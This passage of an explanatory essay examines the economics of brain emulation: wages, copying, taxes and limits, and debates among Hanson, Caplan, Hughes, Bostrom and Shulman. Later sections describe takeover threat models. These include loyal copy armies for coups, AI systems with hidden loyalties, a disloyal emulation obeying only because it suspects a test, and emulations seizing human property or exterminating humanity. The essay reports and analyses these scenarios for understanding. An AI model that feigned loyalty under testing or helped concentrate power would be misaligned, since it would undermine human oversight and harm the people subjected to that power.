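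The rows between the extremes depend on how the owners behave. If two owners could each serve the whole market and competed by cutting prices, the price could fall to $10. Hanson's formula, with its two competitors for each job, seems to assume something like this. If nine owners formed a cartel, they could return to 45 copies at $55.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik 2026) studies the same contrast for AI, using a model in which some workers compete with AI, some help to build it and some do neither. A monopolist charges more for AI than competing sellers would, so firms adopt it more slowly. The workers who compete with AI lose less as a result, and those who build it gain less. Total output is also lower, and the monopolist takes part of what remains. Early in the transition, taxing the monopolist's profit would not raise enough on its own to compensate the workers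 who lose, but later it would. Like the emulations in the example, the AI in this model is sold as a product, but it has no wage and no interests, so the results apply only to the humans.

### Must human wages fall too?

In Hanson's lawyer example, pay falls to the cost of running a copy. That wage could still be high if hardware and electricity stayed expensive, and recent work by economists is mostly about whether they would.

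In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with enough compute. Working emulations with machinery to control would qualify. In his model, a worker is worth the compute it would take to replace her. Her wage can't stay above the price of that compute, because employers would switch. At today's prices this ceiling affects nobody, but it falls as compute gets cheaper.

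So far this agrees with Hanson, but Restrepo finds that total wages end up higher than they were before AGI. To prove this, he imagines moving a representative group of workers into a zone without AGI, where they would work as people did before and produce at least their old wages. If a competitive economy leaves them where they are, they must already be adding at least as much there. Labour's share of total income still falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't.

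The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce things. If the workers in the zone also need land, they have to outbid the machines for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument then fails. Other things are also scarce in Hanson's model. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling the workers, the computers and all other capital raises output by only about 70%, because each new mind has a little less of those other things to work with.

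Restrepo also finds that wages adjust smoothly if compute is the bottleneck. If compute is already plentiful, wages can drop suddenly when someone discovers how to automate a task, and they always drop when that task was the last one a group of workers could do. A finished emulation could do all of a person's tasks at once, so a sudden drop seems more likely if emulation arrives after hardware has become cheap.

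Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the research on full automation in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and find that, under almost any standard assumptions, output would grow much faster and labour's share of it would shrink. The average wage is output times labour's share, divided by the number of workers, so wages could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, and investors build enough factories and tools for everyone, wages return to their original level. If the newcomers have different skills, total wages for the existing population rise.

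In February 2025 Trammell summarized the possibilities in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. His table shows what full automation does to wages when technology makes all uses of capital more productive to the same degree:

| If all inputs double, output | Machines replace workers imperfectly | Machines replace workers perfectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| less than doubles | could go either way | wages fall |
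| doubles | wages rise | could go either way |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Emulations are the clearest candidates for the right-hand column, since a faithful copy of a lawyer has exactly the lawyer's skills. The outcome for them therefore depends on the row. Trammell thinks the middle row describes today's economy reasonably well. Natural resources, the obvious input that nobody can double, receive less than 5% of income, according to Trammell and Korinek.

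Trammell uses this to criticize the common intuition that no one would pay people a decent wage when a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He answers that if a kilowatt-hour could do a day's skilled work, it would be very valuable, power stations would charge accordingly, and the robot would no longer be cheap. The intuition holds for a single industry, but it holds for the whole economy only if something like land runs short.

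This is a good correction to the simplest version of the subsistence argument, but it is less reassuring about emulations because Trammell limits his judgement to economies not too far from the present one. On Hanson's numbers, there would be thousands of times as many working minds within ten years, and a resource that accounts for 5% of income today could matter much more by then.

Wages can also fall without any shortage of land. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where capital can either equip human workers or produce goods on its own. If machines that work alone improve fast enough, investors move their money out of tools for people, and human wages fall because people have less to work with. In a market for emulations, a firm might buy servers instead of desks and delivery vans.

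Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, guesses in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Subsistence here is the bare minimum a human needs to live. In the short run, he worries that AI workers will multiply faster than the railways, factories and roads they need. With a labour exponent of two-thirds, for example, a thousand times as many workers sharing the same total equipment would each earn a tenth as much.

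Barnett thinks faster invention could offset this for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress eventually slows, scarce land and energy will push wages down, as they did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages had a floor then, because people who couldn't eat died and the supply of labour shrank. Machines that need less energy than a person would remove that floor.

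Barnett also answers the objection from trade theory that humans will always have jobs because they will always have a comparative advantage in something. People have a comparative advantage in work where they give up relatively little by doing it instead of something else. Barnett agrees that there will be jobs, but argues that the theory doesn't guarantee wages high enough to buy food. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

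Barnett and Trammell disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Commenting on Trammell's post, Barnett wrote that its conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell replied that he might be the more pessimistic of the two, because investment could shift away from equipment for human workers. They differ mainly over how likely the conditions for falling wages are, and neither has data that could settle the question.

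### The assumptions that matter most

Some of Hanson's assumptions could fail without changing much. His growth model has investors build capital instantly, for example, and nothing ever wears out. More realistic delays would slow the transition. Other failures would change the result:

- **Cheap hardware.** An emulation has to cost less to run than a human earns, and manufacturers have to be able to make a great many of the machines. Until then emulations may be living at subsistence, but they don't threaten anyone's job.
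- **No better machine.** Hanson assumed that people would learn to copy brains before they could write software of equal ability. If AI can do the same work for less, wages follow the cost of the AI, and few employers would want a copied lawyer.
- **Permission to copy and to borrow.** Loans work only if lenders can collect. Hanson suggests that they might refuse anyone whose copy family includes a deliberate defaulter, which the law would have to allow. A strict limit on copying would also keep wages up wherever governments could enforce it.
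- **Secure property.** Humans who live on their investments need the emulations, and whoever governs them, to go on respecting those investments.
- **Independent copiers.** Enough people must be able to offer copies in the same trade without acting together.

Independence looks doubtful for the early years. At Schons's prices for a human scan, very few people would be scanned at first, and their emulations would belong to whoever paid. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if scanning were very expensive compared with copying, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. With a few dozen people spread over hundreds of trades, each trade would have about one supplier, and one company could own them all. The market would start near the top of the ownership table, with high prices and most of the profit going to the owners. It would move down the table only as cheaper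 scans or leaked templates brought in competitors.

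## Would a subsistence economy be bad, and could it be prevented without central control?

Hanson thinks the world could still be good if scans become cheap, templates spread, and pay falls to the cost of running a copy. Most inhabitants would be copies of a few willing people. They would be poor, but he compares them to parents, who accept having less money so that their children can exist. Total wealth would rise, so the winners could in principle compensate everyone whose wages collapse. Hanson also counts a poor copy's existence as good if its life is worth living.

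He defended this last idea in 2006, in an email debate with James Hughes, a bioethicist who had called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". A journal published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Hanson complained, with some justification, that Hughes had mistaken his forecast for a description of what he wanted, but the two also disagreed about what kind of future would be desirable.

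### Is a poor life better than none?

Hanson told Hughes that he was glad others had created him and thought they had done a good thing. The same reasoning counts against raising pay by preventing copies, because those copies would never get to live. In Hanson's growth model, the wage is proportional to *L*<sup>−0.75</sup>, where *L* is the number of workers, if other capital stays fixed. Raising the wage tenfold would therefore mean cutting the number of workers about 22-fold, so roughly 95% of the emulations would never exist.

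Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying do not wrong anyone. He also pointed out that Hanson's view seems to lead to the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small, very happy one. Hanson answered that this had never seemed repugnant to him. He added that the lost lives "need not be decisive" and that nobody should feel very confident about such questions.

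Discoveries about brains won't settle that argument, but how the copies would feel is a more factual question. *The Age of Em* notes that a poor emulation need not be hungry, sick or dirty, and could have excellent entertainment in whatever free time it gets. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 emulation report, says the question is whether the emulation enjoys working constantly, not whether we would (*Superintelligence*, reprinted in part as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom 2017).

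### What a copy's consent is worth

Hanson's comparison with parents relies on the copies having agreed. In *Book Review*, his 2016 essay on *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes one arrangement they might agree to. An employer could give one emulation a holiday every day, make a thousand copies of it each morning, work them for 24 hours and delete them. Each copy would remember a life of constant holidays and start work cheerfully, while 99.9% of the company's emulations would be working at any moment.

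The emulation who agrees to this arrangement has experienced only the holiday. Its copies remember agreeing, but they do all the work and are then deleted. Hanson expects that many emulations wouldn't mind, and would regard the deletion of a short-lived copy as little worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. He may be right, since people who do mind would rarely get copied. But Alexander points out that employers could ignore the 99% of people who are morally horrified by a job if the other 1% will accept it. With selection that strong, someone will consent to almost anything, so consent is weak evidence that an arrangement is good.

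Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, doubts that employers would seek consent. In his June 2016 review, he asked why they wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain. A month later, Caplan (2016) predicted that most emulations would effectively be slaves. He thinks few people would see them as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either, and he expects us to treat them more like video game characters than like animals. Humans would choose which brains to copy and where the copies woke up.

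Owners would also know exactly what each copy could do. They could run a few dozen copies under threat of death, record the results, and punish any later copy that fell short. Slave owners in the past had to guess how much a slave could do, and if they guessed too high, they destroyed their own workforce. In Caplan's example, killing everyone who falls below the 90th percentile of output means killing 90% of the slaves.

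Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, and that the few hundred most productive people alive are not motivated by pain. Caplan answered that those people can quit, and gave the counterexample of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. That is only one case, and those scientists also had American designs obtained by Soviet spies. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, raised the practical problem of supervision. Emulations may run about a thousand times faster than people, so an owner who checked on them daily would see them once every three or four of their years. That is about as much supervision as sailors got on the longest voyages.

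Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, adds that the first people scanned would be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. Scanning would destroy their brains, so they would hardly sign up if they expected to wake up as slaves. He thinks investors could get most of what they want by lending to emulations and collecting the debt. He also notes that slaves have usually been a minority, and puts them at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South. (His figure for the South is much too low. In the 1860 census, nearly a third of the people in the slave states were enslaved.)

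However, Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job in which slavery is profitable. So the first volunteers' expectations seem unlikely to protect anyone for long, because their copies would live under whatever laws exist hundreds or thousands of subjective years later.

Caplan calls his forecast a great outcome because he believes emulations wouldn't be conscious and so couldn't suffer. Anyone who finds his economics plausible but thinks emulations would be conscious should find that outcome horrifying.

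### Would ordinary humans keep their money?

Hanson's critics mostly accept that ordinary humans would start out rich, provided they owned part of the economy. Caplan compares them to a carmaker's shareholders, whom nobody pities for not building the cars themselves. How long humans would stay rich is harder to answer. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that emulations would treat humans as we treat retirees, whose property we leave alone partly because seizing it would endanger everyone else's.

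Caplan turned Hanson's own assumptions against this. If emulations live through thousands of years in one calendar year, that year contains about a hundred generations. Give each generation a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and the chance for the year is

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 40%

Caplan chose the 0.5% for illustration, and his calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, though a century of respect for property might make the next century safer. But Hanson himself says he can offer few guarantees, especially after the first year or two. When the two debated in New York that October, Caplan reported that Hanson gave a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate mankind within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant 30% at most.

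Caplan expects emulations to be docile and pose no threat. Alexander imagines humans in something like Amish enclaves, living comfortably off their investments while an economy they no longer understand goes on around them.

### Minds that work well and enjoy nothing

Bostrom's main worry is what competition would do to the minds themselves. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two bad endings. In one, people replace parts of their own minds with outside services that work better, until little remains except what Hughes, summarising the paper, calls shallow "executive-modules". In the other, "all work and no fun", minds that spend no time on humour, music or friendship outcompete those that do. Neither ending requires coercion. Each replacement can benefit the person who makes it, and the economy can keep growing throughout.

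This problem is separate from low pay. A badly paid emulation who loves her friends still has something of value, and a raise would improve her life, but it would not benefit a process that feels nothing. Higher wages might not even slow the change, because minds that spent the extra money on more copies would outnumber those that spent it on concerts. The worry also applies to Hanson's defence, which depends on the additional lives being worth living.

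Alexander suggests that software could apply a stimulant's effect to one part of an emulated brain, with no body to damage and a backup to restore if the experiment failed. An employer who controlled a worker's reward centre could make her want nothing except to do her current task. Alexander sees little difference between an economy of such workers and what he calls the Ascended Economy, in which automated firms make goods for other automated firms and no people are involved.

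In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson responds that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, letting their minds wander helps people notice problems they miss when focused, and love helps them build working relationships. He also teases Alexander for finding value only in leisure when Alexander himself has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time.

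That is a good reply while nobody knows how to redesign a brain, but it gets weaker as editing improves. One commenter on Hanson's post noted that anyone who developed a version of a worker needing 10% less processing power could license it to a whole industry, so researchers would have a strong incentive to keep reducing what each worker needs. Hanson limits his claim to the early period and says he isn't offering long-term assurances.

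### Taxes, shares and minimum incomes

Several remedies would leave scanners, templates and computers with their many owners. If voters insist on doing something, Hanson would prefer to tax emulations and copies and give the money to whoever loses out.

The earlier example with invented numbers shows what such a tax would do. With *N* copies, a day's work sold for 100 − *N* dollars. Each copy cost $10 a day to run, and free copying led to 90 copies. With a tax of $20 a day on each copy, people would stop at 70 copies, the price would rise to $30, and the government would collect $1,400 a day. A tax of $45 would lead to 45 copies and a price of $55. A single owner would choose the same number of copies and the same price, but under the tax the $2,025 of daily profit would go to the public.

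The copies would still live on $10 a day. Hanson notes that, if each copy is counted separately, this tax takes from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also warned in 1994 that it would be unwise to tax emulations especially heavily, because the groups that revolt are those that a society segregates and exploits.

A national tax office could run this scheme only if it knew how many copies were running. At the $20 rate, a hidden copy costs a third as much as a declared one. An owner could also move the copies to a country without the tax and sell their work over the network. The tax office might then charge the local buyer, but it would have to prove that an emulation had drafted the contract.

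Giving everyone shares in capital would not require counting copies. Hughes asked whether Hanson's idea of exchanging future wages for mutual funds could extend to everyone in rich and poor countries, and said he would welcome that. Ordinary courts and company registers could enforce it. But owners could still cheat by moving profits into firms outside the funds, and if most of the growth happened abroad, the shares' value would depend on whether a foreign government honoured them. If these problems were avoided, shares would protect humans reasonably well, but they would not raise the copies' pay or limit how competition reshapes the copies' minds.

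Hughes prefers a tax-funded guaranteed basic income. This is straightforward for humans, but emulations could spend the income on copying themselves. If running a copy costs $1 a year, a figure Hanson uses, and each copy receives $2, every copy could pay for another and the number of claimants could double every year. The government would have to limit copying or pay each family of copies a single income. Hanson leans against treating families as units, since copies soon diverge, and Hughes mostly agrees. Hughes admitted he found the problem very troubling, and suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

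His proposals for labour law look more practical. He would ban loyalty drugs, cap working hours at 50 a week, and require that emulations use at least 30% of their computing time for themselves. The last rule is directly relevant to Bostrom's worry, and it is fairly cheap. If only 70% of the hardware's time goes to work, an hour of work costs 1/0.7, or about 1.43 times as much. Breaking this rule would therefore give an employer a much smaller advantage than evading a high minimum wage would, though inspectors would have to check what the minds were doing as well as how many there were.

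### Limits on copying

A legal limit is the most direct way to keep emulations' pay up, and Hughes thought it would make perfect sense. Hanson answered with an example in which the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year, hardware costs $1 per worker, and John Smith needs 10,000 workers. If he obeys the law, they cost him $1 million a year. If he secretly copies himself, they cost $10,000 plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers, and his copies won't report him.

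Hanson said that to enforce rules on emulations' pay, the authorities might have to inspect every computer able to run an emulation efficiently. Alternatively, they could estimate how many workers each product requires and investigate any firm that seemed to have too few. He doubted that regulation could raise emulations' pay to more than ten times the unregulated level, because the reward for cheating grows with the gap between regulated and unregulated pay. The authorities would also have to prevent "free wage zones" abroad, which he thought would require global governance. Hughes agreed on this point.

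Hughes expected surveillance to become cheap enough that voters could decide how much of it they wanted. His example was speeding, which the police could almost eliminate by putting a tracker in every car. He conceded that democracies can use such powers badly.

Enforcement would be easiest early on, while one emulation needs something like 20,000 chips in one building and an inspector can find it. Once the same mind runs on a desktop machine, John Smith's scheme becomes realistic. But according to Hanson, if limits only delay emulation, hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so the eventual transition would be more abrupt and the first people copied would have a bigger lead over everyone else.

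### The country that says yes

Even if a country enforced its rules perfectly at home, they might not last. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that a country with strict rules would grow more slowly than one that let emulations copy and delete themselves freely. If economies can double in weeks, the permissive country would soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would drop their rules to keep up, or the permissive country would spread its own values, by force if necessary.

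The argument depends on the difference in growth. Suppose a permissive country starts with 1% of world output. The table shows how long it would take to match all the others combined:

| Source of the growth rates | Permissive country | All others | Time to match them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Age of Em* | doubles every month | double every 16 years | 7 months |
| Hanson's earlier growth model | doubles every 18 months | double every 16 years | 11 years |
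| The most Caplan finds believable | grows 6% a year | grow 3% a year | about 160 years |

The 3% in the bottom row is a rough figure for recent world growth, and Caplan said he would be amazed if emulations doubled the global rate. He thinks resource shortages and ordinary rules such as zoning would limit growth, and he puts the chance that emulation would make the economy double every month at one in a million. Hanson replied that similar obstacles did not stop farming or industry in the end, and that a city or nation with a chance to dominate the world would have good reason to remove them.

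If Caplan is right about growth, national rules could survive for generations. In the table's middle row, governments would have about a decade to reach an agreement. They could also slow the leader by refusing to sell it chips, an effect the table leaves out.

Bostrom concluded in 2004 that only a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level in the world, could maintain such limits permanently. By Hughes's summary, it might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a very powerful AI or even a moral code that everyone followed. It could confine itself to a few rules, as long as nobody could escape them. Bostrom also considered banning the technologies but thought that would sacrifice too much. Shulman likewise expects competition to prevail unless some scheme of global governance can control it, though he thinks rival powers might create one jointly.

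Shulman's argument applies less strongly to Hanson's tax than to a ban. Hanson expects a country that taxes copying to grow more slowly than one that doesn't, but faster than one without emulations, so it would fall behind more slowly than under a ban. A modest tax might last for years if moving abroad is costly. It could support ordinary humans, which is all Hanson wanted it for, but it would leave emulations close to subsistence.

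A flat tax on each copy does little to address Bostrom's argument, because a joyful mind pays the same amount as a joyless one, and if anything the tax favours whichever produces more. A government could charge more for minds that had lost their capacity for enjoyment, but it would first have to detect the loss, and its emulations would then compete with untaxed ones elsewhere.

The case for a singleton depends on what one wants to prevent. Preventing poverty among ordinary humans probably doesn't require one, provided that growth is slow enough for national taxes to work or that other countries respect human property. Guaranteeing every emulation pay far above subsistence probably does, as both Hanson and Hughes accept, and so does permanently limiting what competition does to minds. The strict version would give inspectors access to every computer that can run an emulation efficiently.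 An authority with that access could decide which minds were allowed to run, even if all the scanners and templates stayed in private hands.

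## How could one group turn emulation into lasting power?

Whoever decides which emulated minds may run needs staff to enforce the decision, and staff can refuse. In August 1991 the plotters against Mikhail Gorbachev included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

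Emulation could free a ruler from depending on the loyalty of soldiers and officials. A group with sole access to the technology might fill the army and the ministries with copies of one loyal person. Power could also concentrate without any plot, if many groups start with the technology and the most united families of copies outcompete everyone else. Shulman describes both possibilities in his 2010 paper on superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims.

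### An army copied from one person

In Shulman's method, a ruler first tests the loyalty of a single emulation, the template, because all its copies start with the same motives. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. If the template passes, the ruler can start billions of copies to staff the military, the bureaucracy and the police. Experience would gradually change what the copies believe, so each one works for a short time and is then replaced by a fresh copy of the same saved state. With enough hardware, a copy could watch each resident. Shulman notes that a liberal democracy could use such a staff to enforce its constitution, and that a dictator could use it to make totalitarianism permanent.

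Some invented numbers show how copies differ from ordinary staff. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 1,000 people, each with a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along is

0.99<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. A thousand copies of one template, in much the same situation, would mostly decide the same way, so the chance is close to 99%. (Real soldiers watch what other soldiers do, so their decisions aren't independent either, and the true gap is smaller.) The ruler also takes on a new risk. If the template would refuse, the whole army refuses at once.

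Testing can reduce that risk. A template that obeys in all of 3,000 staged situations probably has a refusal rate below 0.1% in situations of that kind. But a disloyal emulation has reason to obey if it suspects a test. Hanson expects emulations to spend some time in simulations they can't tell from reality, and thinks this would make them especially reliable in unusual situations. For example, an emulated guard ordered to fire on a crowd might obey because the order could be a test.

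Observing the software directly would probably be harder than Shulman implies. If engineers copy a brain without understanding it as a whole, they will have a working mind whose loyalties they can't read. They could experiment, for example by telling one copy to lie and comparing its activity with that of an honest copy, but nobody knows how well this would work.

Frequent replacement has a drawback too. A detective who starts every morning from the same saved state can't remember yesterday's interviews and has to rely on notes. Short terms suit censors and clerks better than detectives or generals, who would need to stay longer and would drift further. But short terms also leave little time for mutiny. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, predicts serious conflict over deletion, but adds that copies with only enough energy and computing time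 for one task could hardly organise a rebellion.

For now, the cost of computing rules all of this out on a large scale. At October 2026 rental prices, one emulation would cost about $480 million a year to run, so a police force of 20,000 copies would cost $9.6 trillion a year. Fifty copies in the posts a ruler worries about most would cost $24 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Emulations would also need robots or drones to do anything physical, so copies would probably take over desk work, such as reading intercepted messages, long before they replaced soldiers.

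### What ended earlier dictatorships

Bryan Caplan, the economist who expects emulations to be docile slaves, argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He says they used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. People don't want to change that much, so the regimes had to threaten them and carry out the threats on a massive scale to be believed. A ruler who can pick a willing servant and copy her emulation doesn't need terror to staff the government. Such a regime might kill fewer people than Stalin's did and still be harder to remove.

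The older regimes were fairly short-lived. In extracts from the chapter, published on the economics site Econlib in 2005, Caplan points out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years before it lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes were bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

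Caplan thinks that whether a totalitarian regime lasts depends mostly on succession, because each new leader must believe in it as much as the last one did. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises his explanation of why new leaders often didn't. News from freer countries gave them the knowledge and the incentive to govern differently. A regime could shut out the news, but then it would fall behind its rivals. Caplan concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem.

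Emulation could help a ruler hold power indefinitely, because a saved copy of him doesn't age. Hanson expects emulated minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, but a ruler could restart from a version of himself saved at fifty. This might still lead to a succession problem, because the old ruler and the fifty-year-old would have an equally good claim to the office, and one of them would have to give it up. Caplan guesses that if Stalin had never aged, there would be an 80% chance that he still ruled Russia. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 emulation report, disagreed when 80,000 Hours asked him the same question.

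Loyal copies would also make foreign ideas less dangerous to a regime. An official could study a rival country's technology for a week and write a report, and then a copy with no exposure to that country could take over. Someone would still have to read and act on such reports, and anyone who did so for years would be exposed to the same influences as Stalin's successors.

The public may never have been much of a check on dictators. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, Caplan (2007) argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution when he claimed that dictators must follow public opinion or be overthrown. If Caplan is right, the main check that loyal copies would remove is the ability of soldiers and officials to refuse orders, as the Alpha unit did.

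A ruler who controlled only one country would still face the threat of foreign armies. Caplan's political worry is therefore world government, which would remove both foreign armies and foreign examples. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could become an excuse to create one. That warning applies to the singleton that Bostrom thought necessary to restrain competition among emulations.

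80,000 Hours thinks the risk is much lower than Caplan's 5%, which he admits involves guesswork. The estimates differ partly because 80,000 Hours is judging totalitarianism that never ends, a stricter condition than a thousand years. In a newer profile, it adds that a regime trying to make itself permanent would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

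Economists and philosophers have since moved much of this argument from emulations to AI. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, ageing and death, social change, and internal rebellion among the things that have made institutions unstable. They argue that with artificial general intelligence, an institution could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

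Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply the point about staff to the near future. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and AI systems that can do those jobs would end that dependence. They worry about leaders who openly replace people with AI systems loyal to the leader, and about developers who hide a loyalty in systems that others then deploy. With emulation, a company that supplied police copies to ten governments could similarly choose a template who was secretly loyal to the company. Investigators could look into that person's past, which they can't do with an AI model, though they might not learn much about her private allegiances.

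### How open competition could favour the most united

Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms even if hundreds of companies and copy families had the technology and none of them wanted to rule anybody. This is because members of a superorganism accept deletion, which allows several practices that self-concerned emulations would resist.

A superorganism could increase its output by running emulations only at their best. People produce much less when they are tired, distracted or bored, and nothing when they are asleep. The superorganism could save an emulation's state regularly and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, it would start a copy from that moment and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

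Training could improve in a similar way. Thousands or millions of copies could each try a different method, the best performer would become the next template, and the superorganism would delete the rest to free the hardware. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill.

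The gains from larger trials shrink quickly. If results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, the best of 1,000 copies will be about 16% better than average and the best of a million about 24% better. A family with a thousandth of the hardware would therefore get two-thirds of the benefit from each round. Small differences can still add up over many rounds, especially if the methods work only on the person they were developed for.

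Members of a superorganism would also refrain from excess copying, because they would care only about the group's success. In the earlier example, a family with a trade to itself ran 45 copies, each earning $45 a day above its running cost. If one of them secretly started a second copy, the price of a day's work would fall by a dollar and the cheat's daily profit would rise from $45 to $88. If all 45 did the same, there would be 90 copies and no profit for anyone. A family that had spent heavily on better training would lose its investment this way. Patents might help, but Shulman expects unusually strong incentives for piracy.

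These gains matter because competition has already pushed pay down to the cost of hardware. Say an ordinary emulation does $10 of work a day on a machine that rents for $10 a day, and a superorganism gets $20 of work from the same machine. The superorganism can offer $15 in rent and still make $5. The ordinary emulation can't pay that and stops running. Even a modest advantage would have this effect, so Shulman concludes that superorganisms could become most of the population in an unregulated market.

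Few people today would accept deletion so readily, but Shulman's argument requires only a few who would. He cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion even if they thought it was death, as a soldier might accept death for her country. Even a selfish emulation would have a reason to make her copies unselfish. If she cares equally about two future copies of herself, she'll want them to care equally about each other.

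### The war that only one side would start

Shulman also thinks that superorganisms would be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction, one populated by superorganisms and the other by self-concerned individuals. Either could destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death. He says that for superorganisms the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, and they could replace the dead as they built new hardware with the spoils of war.

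Growing back from 10% takes about 3.3 doublings. If the economy doubled every month, as Hanson predicts, the winner would recover in less than four months. At roughly today's growth rate, with a doubling every 16 years, recovery would take 53 years. The example therefore depends on very fast growth as well as an unusual attitude to death.

Backups weaken it further. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If the copies survived the retaliation, the self-concerned victims would lose a few minutes of memory and then wait for hardware to run on. They might still vote against the war, because the surviving 10% could decide not to restart them. Hanson also expects emulations to fear war's destruction even if they don't fear death. But the difference between the two powers would be smaller than 90% against nothing.

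### A thousand families

Hanson expects high concentration even without superorganisms. In *The Age of Em* he predicts that most wages will go to the 1,000 most productive copy families. If their founders all came from today's population, they would be one person in eight million. Members would trust their own family more than people now trust an identical twin, and families would borrow, negotiate and take part in politics as units.

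The power this gives anyone depends on the families' relative sizes. If all 1,000 were the same size, 501 of them would together earn just over half the wages. Suppose instead that their sizes followed the pattern of cities in many countries, where the second-largest is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on. The largest family would then earn 13% of the wages, and the top 24 together would earn just over half.

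Neither distribution produces a single ruler. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of families to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with a lot of wasteful lobbying. He also expects emulations to need strong rules against nepotism. A family could still be powerful in one place, for example if it supplied most of the engineers at the power stations and could threaten to stop work.

A copy family would also not necessarily act as a superorganism, because its members may quarrel over money and most may object to being deleted.

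### Hanson's case against superorganisms

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values, since people with different values coordinate every day by trading. He adds that even groups with identical values can coordinate badly.

Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain in a large group. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family do, and a team agrees more than a nation. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. Hanson suspects Shulman of picturing values as a small file that any number of minds could share with almost no effort. He says it is far from obvious that a large mind's values can be separated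 from the rest of it. Even if more sharing were worthwhile, he thinks it would justify only somewhat larger groups than we have now, not one that covers the world.

He also objects to relying on a single template. Copies who do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they've learned into one mind. The best all-rounder may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist. A superorganism that kept returning to one template would therefore lose much of its ability to innovate.

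Hanson thinks that making minds even more loyal would make them worse at something else, perhaps mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams.

Finally, he argues that contracts and property rights would provide most of the gains Shulman describes more easily. Before a copy exists, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. The copy would only need to accept the deal peacefully, which requires much less than devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway to stop other families from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rights within a family would take little extra effort.

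### Which of Shulman's steps hold up

Hanson is persuasive about work at peak performance. In his book, short-lived copies do most of the work, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three without any superorganisms. If ordinary emulations can agree to work this way, they also get $20 of work from the machine in the example, and nobody can outbid them. The saving would still be real, but it would not explain why superorganisms would take over.

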